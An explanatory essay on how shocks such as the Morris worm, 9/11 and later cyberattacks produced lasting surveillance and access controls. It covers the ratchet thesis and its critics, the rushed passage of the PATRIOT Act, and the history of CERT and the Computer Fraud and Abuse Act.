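# How past cyber and terror shocks produced lasting surveillance and access controls

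## The shocks, the controls that followed, and the claim that emergency powers stay

Governments usually respond to a terrorist attack or a large cyberattack by increasing surveillance of people and networks and tightening access controls. Politicians often present the new measures as temporary, and some do end, but others are still in force decades later. Scholars disagree about why those measures last and whether they are typical.

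A *shock* is a sudden, widely noticed attack or failure that puts a danger at the top of the political agenda. Most of the measures that follow are surveillance controls or access controls. A *surveillance control* lets the state, or a firm acting for it, collect or search information about people or networks. For example, a roadside camera may log every passing number plate for the police. An *access control* determines who may enter, use, buy or connect to something, usually by checking identity or requiring permission, as when a traveller has to show identification before boarding a plane. One measure can be both. When a bank checks a new customer's passport, it controls access to an account, and the copy it keeps is a record that investigators can ask for later.

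Most of the evidence comes from four episodes. The first was the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. The second was the 9/11 attacks, in which hijackers from the terrorist group al-Qaeda crashed four airliners in the United States on 11 September 2001. The third was a pair of cyberattacks in 2017. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, while NotPetya, a few weeks later, looked like ransomware but only destroyed data. The fourth came in 2021, when a ransomware gang broke into Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast.

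| Shock | Date | Harm | Main control that followed | In force in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | Slowed or stopped an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | A response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the first jury conviction under a 1986 law against unauthorised computer access | Yes. The centre still operates and the law has no end date |
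| 9/11 | 11 September 2001 | Killed nearly 3,000 people | The USA PATRIOT Act, with wider powers to collect records, and federal airport screening | Partly. Section 215, the Act's part on business records, lapsed in 2020; most of the Act and the screening remain |
| WannaCry and NotPetya | 12 May and 27 June 2017 | Hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals; NotPetya alone cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate | Security and incident-reporting duties for essential services in the EU and Britain, from May 2018 | Yes, in the EU in a wider form |
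| Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021 | Halted the largest US fuel pipeline for five days | Security directives, which are binding orders that the US Transportation Security Administration can issue without the usual public consultation | Renewed yearly through at least 2025; the agency proposed a permanent rule in 2024 |

The 2017 row doesn't fit the pattern well. European governments had agreed on those duties in 2016, so WannaCry and NotPetya cannot have caused them, though the attacks may well have made people take them more seriously. The last column is also less clear-cut than its heading implies, mainly because people mean different things when they call a power permanent.

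### What "permanent" can mean

The claim that emergency powers stay most plainly means that the law has no end date and remains in force until legislators repeal it. Congress put expiry dates on some parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed in October 2001, but not on most of it. One part with no expiry date made it easier for the FBI to issue national security letters, which are demands for records that need no judge's approval. Austen Givens's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013) puts the number of these letters at about 8,000 in 2000 and 56,000 in 2004.

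A power can also outlast its end date if legislators keep renewing it. Section 702, the 2008 US provision for collecting, without individual warrants, the communications of foreigners abroad who use US services, had lasted almost eighteen years this way by April 2026, but the renewals were getting harder. The public radio station Michigan Public (2026) reported that the House of Representatives rejected a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, and Congress settled for an extension to 30 April. Hours before that deadline, Congress passed another extension, for 45 days, which cleared the House by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

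The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. On 11 June the House refused a further extension, and the statute expired the following night for the first time since 2008. The privacy group EPIC explained in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that the surveillance would continue because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had already certified the programme through March 2027, and that certification outlives the statute. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies therefore still had a legal duty to hand over material. Some lawmakers worried that a company might go to court and stop supplying intelligence while the case ran, though advocates on all sides expected such a challenge to fail. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Michigan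 Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could easily have avoided.

Finally, institutions can remain even when the law changes. After 9/11, state and local governments set up fusion centres, offices where police and intelligence agencies pool information, with federal support. Every state now has at least one, and some have moved on to helping with lower-level crime, according to States Newsroom's *How 9/11 changed the way America surveils its citizens*. The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which bring federal agents and local police together, grew from 35 in 2001 to more than 100, according to Responsible Statecraft's *9/11 militarized law enforcement and made every American a suspect*. None of these offices closes when a surveillance statute expires. David Viola, who teaches at the Center on Terrorism at John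 Jay College, told States Newsroom that "they're going nowhere, for better or worse".

Whether a measure counts as permanent can depend on how the word is defined. Section 702 was never permanent in the sense of having no end date, because Congress always gave it one. But Congress kept renewing it, which made it permanent in effect until June 2026. Agencies may still collect under it until at least March 2027, with or without a new vote. Whether institutions lasted is not much help as a test here, because the NSA and the surveillance court are both older than the provision.

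Givens reached this verdict in 2013, after opponents had spent twelve years trying and failing to repeal or trim parts of the PATRIOT Act, and administrations of both parties had renewed the provisions that were due to expire. Section 215 looked permanent then, but it lapsed in 2020.

### The ratchet thesis

The best-known argument that emergency powers stay is the ratchet thesis, from the economist Robert Higgs's 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. The thesis is that state powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back.

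Higgs drew the process as a graph with five stages, which Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, quotes: normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and normality after it. The vertical axis is the logarithm of an ideal index of the size of government, so a straight rising line means steady percentage growth. Government was already growing, so a larger government after a war than before it is little evidence of a ratchet. For the ratchet to hold, government after retrenchment must be larger than its earlier growth would have made it by then. A summary by the book's publisher, the Independent Institute, adds a stronger claim, which could be false even if the ratchet holds, that the legacies of each crisis also made government grow faster in the calm years that followed.

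His evidence was about economic powers. During the First World War, the US government took over the railway, ocean shipping, telephone and telegraph industries. It gave most of them back, but Higgs and Twight (1987), in *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights*, list what remained: higher tax rates, a 1920 law that returned the railways to their owners under very heavy regulation, and a belief among prominent businessmen that government direction of the economy could work. Officials drew on that wartime experience during the Depression, and on the experience of both periods during the Second World War. A peacetime military draft followed in 1948.

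Higgs and his co-author, the economist Charlotte Twight, also give reasons why the powers remain after the emergency. Officials get better at running controls while it lasts. Because the controls are partial and daily life goes on, earlier warnings of tyranny start to look silly. Some people build careers inside the new system and come to like it. Above all, the public gets used to it, and once the danger has passed, too few people want the old arrangement back. Higgs and Twight regard this change in beliefs as the most important legacy, more important than any statute or agency.

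Higgs did not claim that every crisis works like this. In the depression of the 1890s, with unemployment at 18 percent, President Grover Cleveland resisted demands for federal relief. The Independent Institute summary presents this as evidence that a crisis enlarges government only where the prevailing ideology allows it. Higgs also did not write about surveillance, although the book's last page names terrorism among the crises likely to bring governments new powers. Others extended the argument to surveillance after 9/11. Givens, for example, argues that each anti-terrorism law can set a new baseline of normality for the next.

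### Posner and Vermeule's objection

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the thesis that emergency powers stay has not been challenged enough. As they describe it, the president and the agencies come out of each emergency with more power than they had before. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they object that no one has identified a mechanism that lets powers grow but keeps them from shrinking again. They also find it implausible that people would consent to emergency changes on the terms the theory assumes. Presumably, voters who had seen earlier powers persist would demand stricter terms the next time.

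Posner and Vermeule also argue that the ratchet theory fits the historical record poorly. Executive power has grown, but they think long-run changes in technology and population explain that better than repeated emergencies do. They say believers in the ratchet overlook movement in the opposite direction, above all the rise of individual rights. In *The Longest Battle*, a review of a book on wartime by the historian Mary Dudziak, Posner adds that American responses to war vary enormously. Sometimes the country imposes strict limits on liberty, sometimes it imposes none, and sometimes the limits fade over time, which is hard to explain if emergency powers accumulate.

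A power may also stay because people learned something. The 9/11 attacks revealed that airline security had rested on a false assumption, that hijackers would not be willing to die and could not fly the plane themselves. In a later exchange, Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, argue that much of the support for stricter security afterwards may have been a simple recalculation of costs and benefits. If so, going back to the rules of August 2001 would have been a mistake, and the survival of the new ones needs no ratchet to explain it. (Whether courts should therefore defer to governments in an emergency is a separate argument.)

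The objection that there is no mechanism seems too strong if it covers Higgs, who offered several. A fairer objection is that his reasons explain why a power is hard to remove, which is true of most laws, but explain less well why the same politics that made it so easy to adopt don't make it easy to repeal. Givens explains this better. A politician who repeals an anti-terrorism law a week before an attack will lose their career, even if the repeal had nothing to do with the attack. No one faces a comparable penalty for leaving an unnecessary law in place. This difference would make powers easier to add than to remove.

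But the first reason Givens gives for why such laws last is that they may work, which is also Posner and Vermeule's explanation. A law would stay on the books whether it lasted for that reason or the other, so its survival alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What would count as evidence

A control that remains while the threat remains is very weak evidence for the ratchet. Posner makes this point about airport checkpoints in his review, where he says people tolerate the checks because they make them safer, not because anyone promised they would end. Stronger evidence would be controls that outlast the danger, or that officials keep after finding that they achieve little. Posner and Vermeule's view would be supported by powers that shrink as the threat recedes, and by remaining controls that pass an honest review.

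Higgs expects some emergency powers to be rolled back, so listing which provisions lapsed and which survived neither refutes nor proves his thesis. Frequent full returns to the earlier position would seriously weaken it.

Higgs's own defense of the thesis also makes it harder to test. Economists had tested it on government spending and found no lasting jump. Higgs replied in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008) that the most important legacies are institutional and ideological. His example was a generation of Americans who came out of wartime service with a taste for power and a network of contacts, which budget data would not show. He may be right, but it is very hard to show that a legacy of attitudes is absent, so the thesis becomes harder to refute the more it relies on such legacies. Laws, budgets, staff numbers and the ways agencies use a database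 would be better evidence for both sides.

Legislators refused to renew Section 702, a major surveillance power, and it lapsed in June 2026. The lapse is only weak evidence for Posner and Vermeule, because the court's certification kept the collection going and legislators therefore risked little by refusing. A lapse that stopped the collection would have been a much better test of whether politicians will risk the blame for ending it.

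The effects of technology are probably the hardest to separate from those of the 9/11 attacks. Since 2001 Americans have acquired smartphones and social media accounts, and police have acquired plate readers, camera networks and location data that companies first gathered for commercial reasons. Gregory Nojeim, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, described the period to States Newsroom as a "perfect storm" of wider legal powers and better tools. Much of this might have happened without 9/11. It would help to compare the United States with countries that bought the same technology over the same years but suffered no comparable attack. If their police now watch people about as closely, the shock explains less than Higgs's followers suppose. Much less surveillance in those countries would strengthen the case for the ratchet.

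## How a shock gets measures passed that were already drafted

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the 9/11 attacks. Congress could move that fast partly because much of the text already existed in proposals that earlier Congresses had rejected or let drop. This matters for the ratchet thesis because, if officials already wanted a power, the shock explains when they got it much better than why they wanted it.

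An attack usually pushes one danger to the top of the news, and politicians want something to propose within days. Writing a new law normally takes months, so officials turn to drafts they already have. Leaders then tend to shorten the debate, and legislators who would have objected at another time worry that voters will blame them for the next attack.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposed solutions and politics mostly develop separately, and that a new policy gets its chance when the three come together. He called this brief period a *policy window*. A crisis can open one, as Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*.

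Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined a potential *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or signals harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

The attention that follows a shock often produces no new law. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of school shootings, which dominate the agenda but seldom change the law, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

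Birkland himself applied the idea to 9/11 in *The World Changed Today* (2004). Specialists already had plenty of proposals about terrorism, and he concluded that the attacks opened a window for changes based largely on "preexisting ideas". Cockpit security was an exception, where he found some innovation.

### From attack to signature in 45 days

On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Bush told his attorney general, John Ashcroft, to make sure such an attack could not happen again. Ashcroft gave the job to Viet Dinh, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Policy. Dinh asked prosecutors and agents around the country what they needed and collected about fifty proposals, most of which had been put forward before, according to Wong (2005), in *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I*. One of the lawyers helping him had worked on the measures that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.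 On 13 September, Dinh expected to have a package ready the next day.

The Senate didn't wait for it, and on 13 September attached a separate set of anti-terrorism measures, including wider wiretapping powers, to a spending bill. Senators received the text about thirty minutes before the debate, which lasted about half an hour. Jon Kyl, one of the sponsors, told them that some of the text came from a bill the Senate had passed a year and a half earlier.

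Ashcroft delivered the administration's full proposal on 19 September and wanted it passed within days. On 24 September he told Congress that every day under the old laws gave terrorists "a competitive advantage". But that afternoon, according to Wong, all the Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee and a few Republicans objected to the timetable, and the chairman delayed the bill's amendment session by a week.

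Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, described what happened next in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). Ashcroft appeared before the committee for an hour and three quarters on 25 September, and had still not answered members' written questions when the final bill came up for a vote a month later. Leahy and the administration agreed on several disputed points on 30 September, but the administration went back on the agreement over the next two days. Leahy and the Senate's leaders introduced a compromise bill on 4 October. To save time, they did not send it to the committee, where members would normally have reviewed it and proposed changes.

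The Senate passed that bill on 11 October by 96 votes to 1. Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, who cast the only vote against it, had offered three amendments, none of which passed (ACLU 2001).

The House Judiciary Committee had meanwhile written a milder bill, in which some of the powers would expire in 2003, PBS (2001) reported. House leaders replaced it on the morning of 12 October with a text close to the Senate's. Members could not amend the new text, according to the Association of College & Research Libraries. They passed it the same day by 337 votes to 79 (Voteview, *107th Congress > House > Vote 382*, 2001).

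House leaders also skipped the joint committee of both chambers that would normally have reconciled the two versions, and negotiators settled the differences informally. The House passed the result on 24 October by 357 to 66, using a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority (Voteview lists it as a motion to suspend the rules). The Senate passed it on 25 October by 98 to 1, and Bush signed the Act the next day.

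It is hard to say how far fear of blame produced those majorities. Leahy's speech is the best evidence for it. He said he had "acquiesced" in some proposals despite misgivings, and he called one new power, which lets investigators share material from criminal cases with intelligence agencies, an invitation to abuse without special safeguards. He still urged senators to vote for the bill, but he also had reasons on the merits to support it. Negotiators had added a four-year expiry date, which the administration tried to remove, for some of the surveillance powers, and a right to sue the government over leaked wiretap material. Feingold opposed the Act and won re-election in 2004, so opposition was not necessarily ruinous. Legislators may have overestimated the political risk, but that would have affected their votes just as much as a real risk.

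### Provisions that had failed before

Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, on secret searches, is the clearest case of a revived proposal. It lets officers with a warrant enter a place unannounced, examine what they find and notify the occupant later, as the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) explains. The Clinton administration had included a similar power in an earlier draft bill on electronic security. In *CESA lives* (May 2000), Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a provision with the same purpose had appeared in bills on methamphetamine and bankruptcy. That provision would have covered ordinary criminal cases.

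*Fourth Amendment Sneak Attack*, a commentary from the same year, predicted that if Congress took the provision out of those bills, Clinton would try to slip it into a huge budget bill. WorldNetDaily's *Senate Bill Rewrites Search-Seizure Laws* (2000) reported that a public outcry had stopped the provision by October. WorldNetDaily is a partisan source, but the provision certainly did not become law that year. Congress enacted it in 2001 with no expiry date.

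In May 1995, a month after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed a definition of domestic terrorism very similar to the Act's, together with wider powers to tap phones in an emergency. The Senate set his amendment aside in a largely party-line vote. Ashcroft, then a Republican senator, voted against Lieberman, as Leahy reminded his colleagues in 2001.

Roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, are a third example. Wong says Dinh's team took them "off the shelf" from the 1996 anti-terrorism legislation. Congress had removed a broader roving wiretap provision from that legislation before passing it.

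Some of the revived proposals had nothing to do with surveillance. In 2000 Leahy tried to give a federal office more freedom to help victims of terrorism, but dropped the idea to keep both parties' support. The 2001 Act included it, so the shock also helped legislators who were uneasy about the rest of the bill pass measures they wanted.

An earlier rejection doesn't show that a proposal was bad. Ashcroft may have changed his mind about wiretaps because he learned something about terrorism from 9/11, which is how Posner and Vermeule would explain it. He may also have been readier to trust a president of his own party. The first explanation is much weaker for Section 213. The power that passed was not limited to terrorism, and the attacks provided no evidence about whether police should search homes secretly in drug cases. Asking whether the event provided relevant evidence seems a useful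 test for any measure that follows a shock, because it separates proposals that became more reasonable from those that only became easier to pass.

### Birmingham and Oklahoma City

Britain moved even faster in 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, introduced the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill within a week. Parliament debated it through the night, and it became law on 29 November. The Act banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA), allowed police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. Jenkins called the powers draconian. Parliament approved them for six months, then repeatedly renewed them.

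Unlike the American legislation, Jenkins's bill borrowed heavily from a 1939 law that had been passed against an earlier IRA bombing campaign and had lapsed in the 1950s. Officials thus had a tested model that Parliament had once accepted. Ministers can point to experience with a lapsed power, so reviving it may be easier than passing one that was rejected.

After the Oklahoma City bombing, by contrast, Congress took four years to pass one proposal. Senator Dianne Feinstein's original 1995 bill would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about how to make a bomb. Congress first asked the Justice Department to study the free-speech problem, and passed the measure in 1999. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the final version was narrower, covering only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.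 The delay gave critics time to point out that the first draft could have applied to chemistry teachers and publishers. This probably helped to narrow the bill, although the courts might well have struck down the broad version anyway.

### The pattern in other countries

After 9/11, many governments that had suffered no comparable attack also passed counterterrorism laws. *Hijacking Counterterrorism* (Cody 2012), using legal data compiled with Human Rights Watch, counts 142 countries that adopted or revised more than 260 such laws in less than a decade. Few of these countries faced rising deadly political violence. Cody attributes much of this legislation to the United States and the United Nations, which promoted it through compulsory reporting, training and foreign aid.

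For these countries, the model often came from abroad. Cody also argues that officials welcomed the laws as protection against domestic opponents, and he finds that a few states, many of them undemocratic, made most of the arrests. His count shows how widely the laws spread, but it can't show how many of the 260 would have passed anyway or how many made much difference.

In *Law, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Terrorism*, Douglas (2014) compared the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He found that attacks create pressure for quick responses, which often give governments more power, but that an emergency is neither necessary nor sufficient for laws that do so. Britain, for example, passed a broad Terrorism Act in 2000, the year before 9/11. Douglas also suggests testing whether haste is to blame for harsh laws by looking at countries that deliberated at length. If their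 laws were just as severe, the speed of passage would explain less than critics suppose.

### San Bernardino, where no law followed

On 2 December 2015 a married couple inspired by Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used but could not unlock it. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger every other customer.

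Some officials had been expecting such an opportunity. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, emailed colleagues that Congress was hostile to a law on encrypted devices, but that this could change after an attack in which encryption had hindered investigators. The Washington Post reported the email that September.

Even after the San Bernardino shooting in December 2015, Congress passed no law requiring companies to give investigators access to encrypted data. The Obama administration had decided in October not to seek legislation, so it had no bill ready. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft in April 2016 that would have required companies to hand over readable data when a court ordered it. The White House declined to back the draft, security experts criticized it as unworkable, and the senators never formally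 introduced it. The FBI had also lost its best argument in March, when it paid an outside party to open the shooter's phone and dropped its case against Apple.

The lack of an agreed draft and the divided executive both fit the account well. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, was among those who defended strong encryption. Opponents were also much better placed than in 2001. Feingold had one evening and three amendments then, while this time one of the richest companies in the world had its own lawyers and a court case that kept the argument going for weeks.

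Such reasons are easy to fit to a case afterwards, though. An analyst can say the window was open whenever a law passes, and that some condition was missing whenever none does. Signé notes a long-running criticism that Kingdon's framework is so flexible that scholars disagree about whether it makes testable predictions. A fairer test would check before the next shock whether a finished draft exists, whether the government agrees on it, and whether anyone with money and standing would fight it.

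## How the Morris worm left a response centre and a broad computer crime law

The Morris worm was the first large attack on the internet, and federal officials had no plan for it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 already prohibited unauthorised computer access, but prosecutors had never used it against a program that copied itself. Within six weeks of the attack, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, had set up a team to coordinate repairs after future attacks. In 1990 a jury convicted the worm's author under the 1986 law. The team and the law still exist, and Congress has since made the law much broader.

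### What the worm did, and how many machines it hit

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how weak the security of computer networks was. On 2 November 1988 he released the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. It got into other computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using connections between machines that allowed logins without a password, and guessing passwords.

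Morris meant the worm to spread quietly. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and usually moved on if the computer reported one. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often these checks would occur. Copies piled up until machines slowed to a crawl or crashed. When he realized this, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help.

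The worm destroyed no files. University programmers did most of the repair work, and most sites were clear of it within two days.

Most accounts say the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, a figure that started as a guess. The evening after the release, a Boston television crew interviewed two of MIT's computing managers, who said that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about a tenth of MIT's 2,000. Reporters then applied that fraction to the whole internet. The MIT programmers who fought the worm later wrote in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the infection rate was "a pure guess", though it had seemed reasonable at the time.

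Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), was also sceptical. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) points out that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who had asked users over the internet told the auditors that 1,000 to 3,000 machines was a more accurate count, and put the cost at anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million. His lower count deserves more weight, since he at least asked people at other sites. Yet AUSCERT's *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026), a white paper from an Australian response team, presents the guess as fact, saying the worm disrupted "over 6,000 machines".

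### A response centre with no authority

The worm showed that internet users had no central contact for help during an attack. The internet consisted of more than 500 separate networks, and no agency ran all of them. GAO found that people who spotted the worm didn't know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but also cut them off from news of the fixes. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice and had no specialist on site to judge which fix was reliable.

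William Scherlis, a DARPA official, wrote a memo recommending a "National Computer Infection Action Team", according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to base a team there. DARPA announced the team on 6 December as the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT).

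Creating CERT was much quicker than writing a law, and the proposal clearly addressed a problem that the Morris worm had just revealed. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act, on secret searches, did not address a problem revealed by the September 11 attacks.

The CERT Coordination Center began with five people and more than a hundred outside specialists on call. One of its staff, DeHart (1989), told a mailing list that CERT's mission was to "supplement existing mechanisms" through which experts helped each other informally. It offered a contact point at any hour and passed on information about flaws and repairs. It could not make a site install a fix or report a break-in, or monitor anyone's traffic. GAO wrote that "CERT has no authority" and that its staff knew they would have to earn the trust of internet users before anyone acted on their advice.

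The team was never wholly separate from the security agencies, though. DARPA (1988) listed investigative agencies among the contacts the team would develop, and by June 1989 the team was building working relationships with the FBI and the NSA's computer security centre.

Other countries and industries copied the model. In the early 1990s, three Australian universities founded the team that became AUSCERT. FIRST, an international association of response teams, dates from 1990 and now has more than 837 member teams in 115 countries, SecurityBrief UK reports. Many are company or university teams with no legal powers.

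Governments often fund national teams, which can often compel regulated industries to report incidents, according to AUSCERT. It warns that people may come to see these teams as an extension of state surveillance, though AUSCERT is funded by members' subscriptions and has an interest in drawing that contrast. India shows how far a team's powers can grow. In April 2022 its national team, CERT-In, ordered companies to report incidents within six hours. It also told providers of virtual private networks, services that hide a user's location, to record their customers' names and addresses and keep them for five years. Several providers moved their servers out of India instead. The order combined surveillance with a duty on firms to verify their customers' identities, and it came from an organisation with the same name and basic job as the team in Pittsburgh.

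The original centre has stayed closer to its first purpose. On 16 November 2026 the CERT Coordination Center published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*, a public warning about a flaw in software for Apple computers and much the sort of notice its founders had in mind. In 2023 its host institute started a similar team for security flaws in AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the team as focused on systems of interest to defence and national security organisations.

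Investigators have used the institute's work at least once. In 2014 its researchers, funded by the Defense Department, were studying Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. They identified some users' internet addresses, which the FBI obtained by subpoena. A federal judge confirmed this in 2016 in the case of a man accused of helping to run an online drug market. Nobody had given the institute power to monitor people, but it held records that the government could demand.

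### The appeal in United States v. Morris

In June 1989 it was unclear whether Morris had broken any federal law. No statute dealt specifically with viruses or worms. The 1986 Act did not define "access", and GAO doubted whether sending a virus by e-mail, an ordinary and permitted way to reach a computer, would count as unauthorised access. Two bills to close the gap were before Congress. Prosecutors used the 1986 Act anyway, and Morris became the first person a jury convicted under it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

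Prosecutors charged Morris under the part of the Act that covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Federal interest computers were mainly government and bank computers, along with any computers in different states used in the same offence. Morris raised two objections on appeal.

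Morris first argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, so prosecutors had to prove he meant to stop people using their computers. The government replied that the comma between the two phrases showed that the word applied only to access. The judges did not think the comma was enough to decide the question, so they turned to the law's legislative history.

The 1984 version put the word "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. When Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, it changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. Congress said it wanted the stricter word to protect people who got into someone else's files by accident. That concern is about entering a computer and has little to do with what happens afterwards.

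Morris replied that other provisions in the Act stated a mental requirement twice only because the two requirements differed. The judges pointed out that the 1984 version had used the same word both times, which showed that Congress could repeat a requirement when it wanted to. Morris also had some support from Congress's own reports, one of which described the offence as "malicious damage". The Second Circuit acknowledged this language but gave more weight to the change in the text. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only that he intended the access. His wish to do no harm and his attempt to stop the worm were no defence. Another appeals court rejected the same argument in 1996, as the law professor Orin Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review*.

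Morris's second objection was that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, which this part of the Act did not punish. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone with such an account could send mail to other machines on the internet or look up their users.

The judges disagreed for several reasons. Morris had not used the mail and look-up programs "in any way related to their intended function", but had found holes in them that let him into other computers. The worm had also guessed passwords and entered machines where he had no account. Congress had said the provision was aimed at "outsiders", but its example was a Labor Department employee who breaks into an FBI computer, so permission to use one machine did not excuse breaking into another. Morris had also weakened his case by conceding that he was guilty of a lesser offence, which itself required access without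 authorisation.

Morris had also asked the trial court to define "authorization" for the jury. The appeals court said no definition was needed, because the word was in common use and had no technical or ambiguous meaning. This was reasonable for a worm that guessed passwords, but later courts disagreed for more than a decade about what the word meant in harder cases.

### How Congress widened the law

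The two bills of 1989 did not pass, but Congress adopted their main ideas five years later, when it criminalized transmitting harmful code and gave victims the right to sue. It then amended the Act four more times by 2008.

| Year | Main changes | Occasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | Covered the sending of harmful code and damage by insiders; allowed victims to sue | Gaps in the 1986 text, some of which the worm had exposed |
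| 1996 | Replaced "federal interest computer" with "protected computer", meaning any computer used in interstate commerce or communication | The spread of networks |
| 2001 | Added computers abroad that affect US commerce; doubled the longest sentences for intentional damage | 9/11, through the PATRIOT Act |
| 2002 | Allowed life sentences for attacks that knowingly or recklessly cause death | 9/11, through the law that created the Department of Homeland Security |
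| 2008 | Dropped the requirement that the theft of information cross state lines; made damage to ten or more computers a felony whatever the loss | Identity theft |

The 1994 changes also affected the question of intent, on which Morris had lost. *CFAA Background*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, describes them as moving the law's focus towards malicious intent and the harm done, though an intruder could still be guilty of causing damage by accident. The law has become a little more lenient on this point, and a first offender who breaks in deliberately but causes damage without intending it or being reckless now usually faces only a misdemeanour charge.

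The Act became much harsher in most other ways. In a 2010 article, which Reason (2012) quotes, Kerr wrote that a narrow law had become "breathtakingly broad" and might regulate every use of every computer in the country. The word "authorization" mattered far more once the Act protected almost every computer. If authorisation depends on an employer's rules or a website's terms of service, a private company can in effect decide what is a federal crime.

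In 2008, prosecutors tested whether breaking a website's rules could be a computer crime. They charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a false profile on the social network MySpace to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. Drew's conduct was cruel, but the alleged computer crime was breaking the site's rules. TeachPrivacy's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* records one lawyer's argument that the statute "neatly fits the facts". A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but the judge threw out the verdict because a law that made criminal liability depend on a site's terms of service would be too vague.

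### Swartz, security researchers and the narrowing of the law

The best-known prosecution under the Act was that of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist. He used MIT's network to download millions of academic articles from the archive JSTOR, and changed his computer's address when administrators tried to block him. By September 2012 he faced thirteen felony charges, eleven of them under the Act, and possibly decades in prison. Prosecutors said they would have accepted a sentence of about six months. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before the case reached trial.

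Many people blamed the breadth of the law. Members of Congress introduced Aaron's Law, a bill that would have stopped prosecutors from treating a breach of terms of service as a crime, but it did not pass. Kerr thought the charges were a fair reading of the statute, though he also wanted Congress to narrow it. If he was right, lower penalties would have done more for Swartz than a clearer definition of authorisation, which might not have saved him because he had worked around attempts to keep him out.

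Security researchers complained that the law put their work at legal risk. They find flaws by making programs do things their designers never intended, which is close to how the Second Circuit described Morris's offence. A researcher who tests a company's website without permission could therefore face prosecution or a lawsuit, even after reporting the flaw privately. In 2013 a judge sentenced Andrew Auernheimer to 41 months in prison after he and a colleague collected about 114,000 e-mail addresses from an AT&T website that did not protect them with a password. Auernheimer was not a model researcher, since he had passed the addresses to a journalist. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

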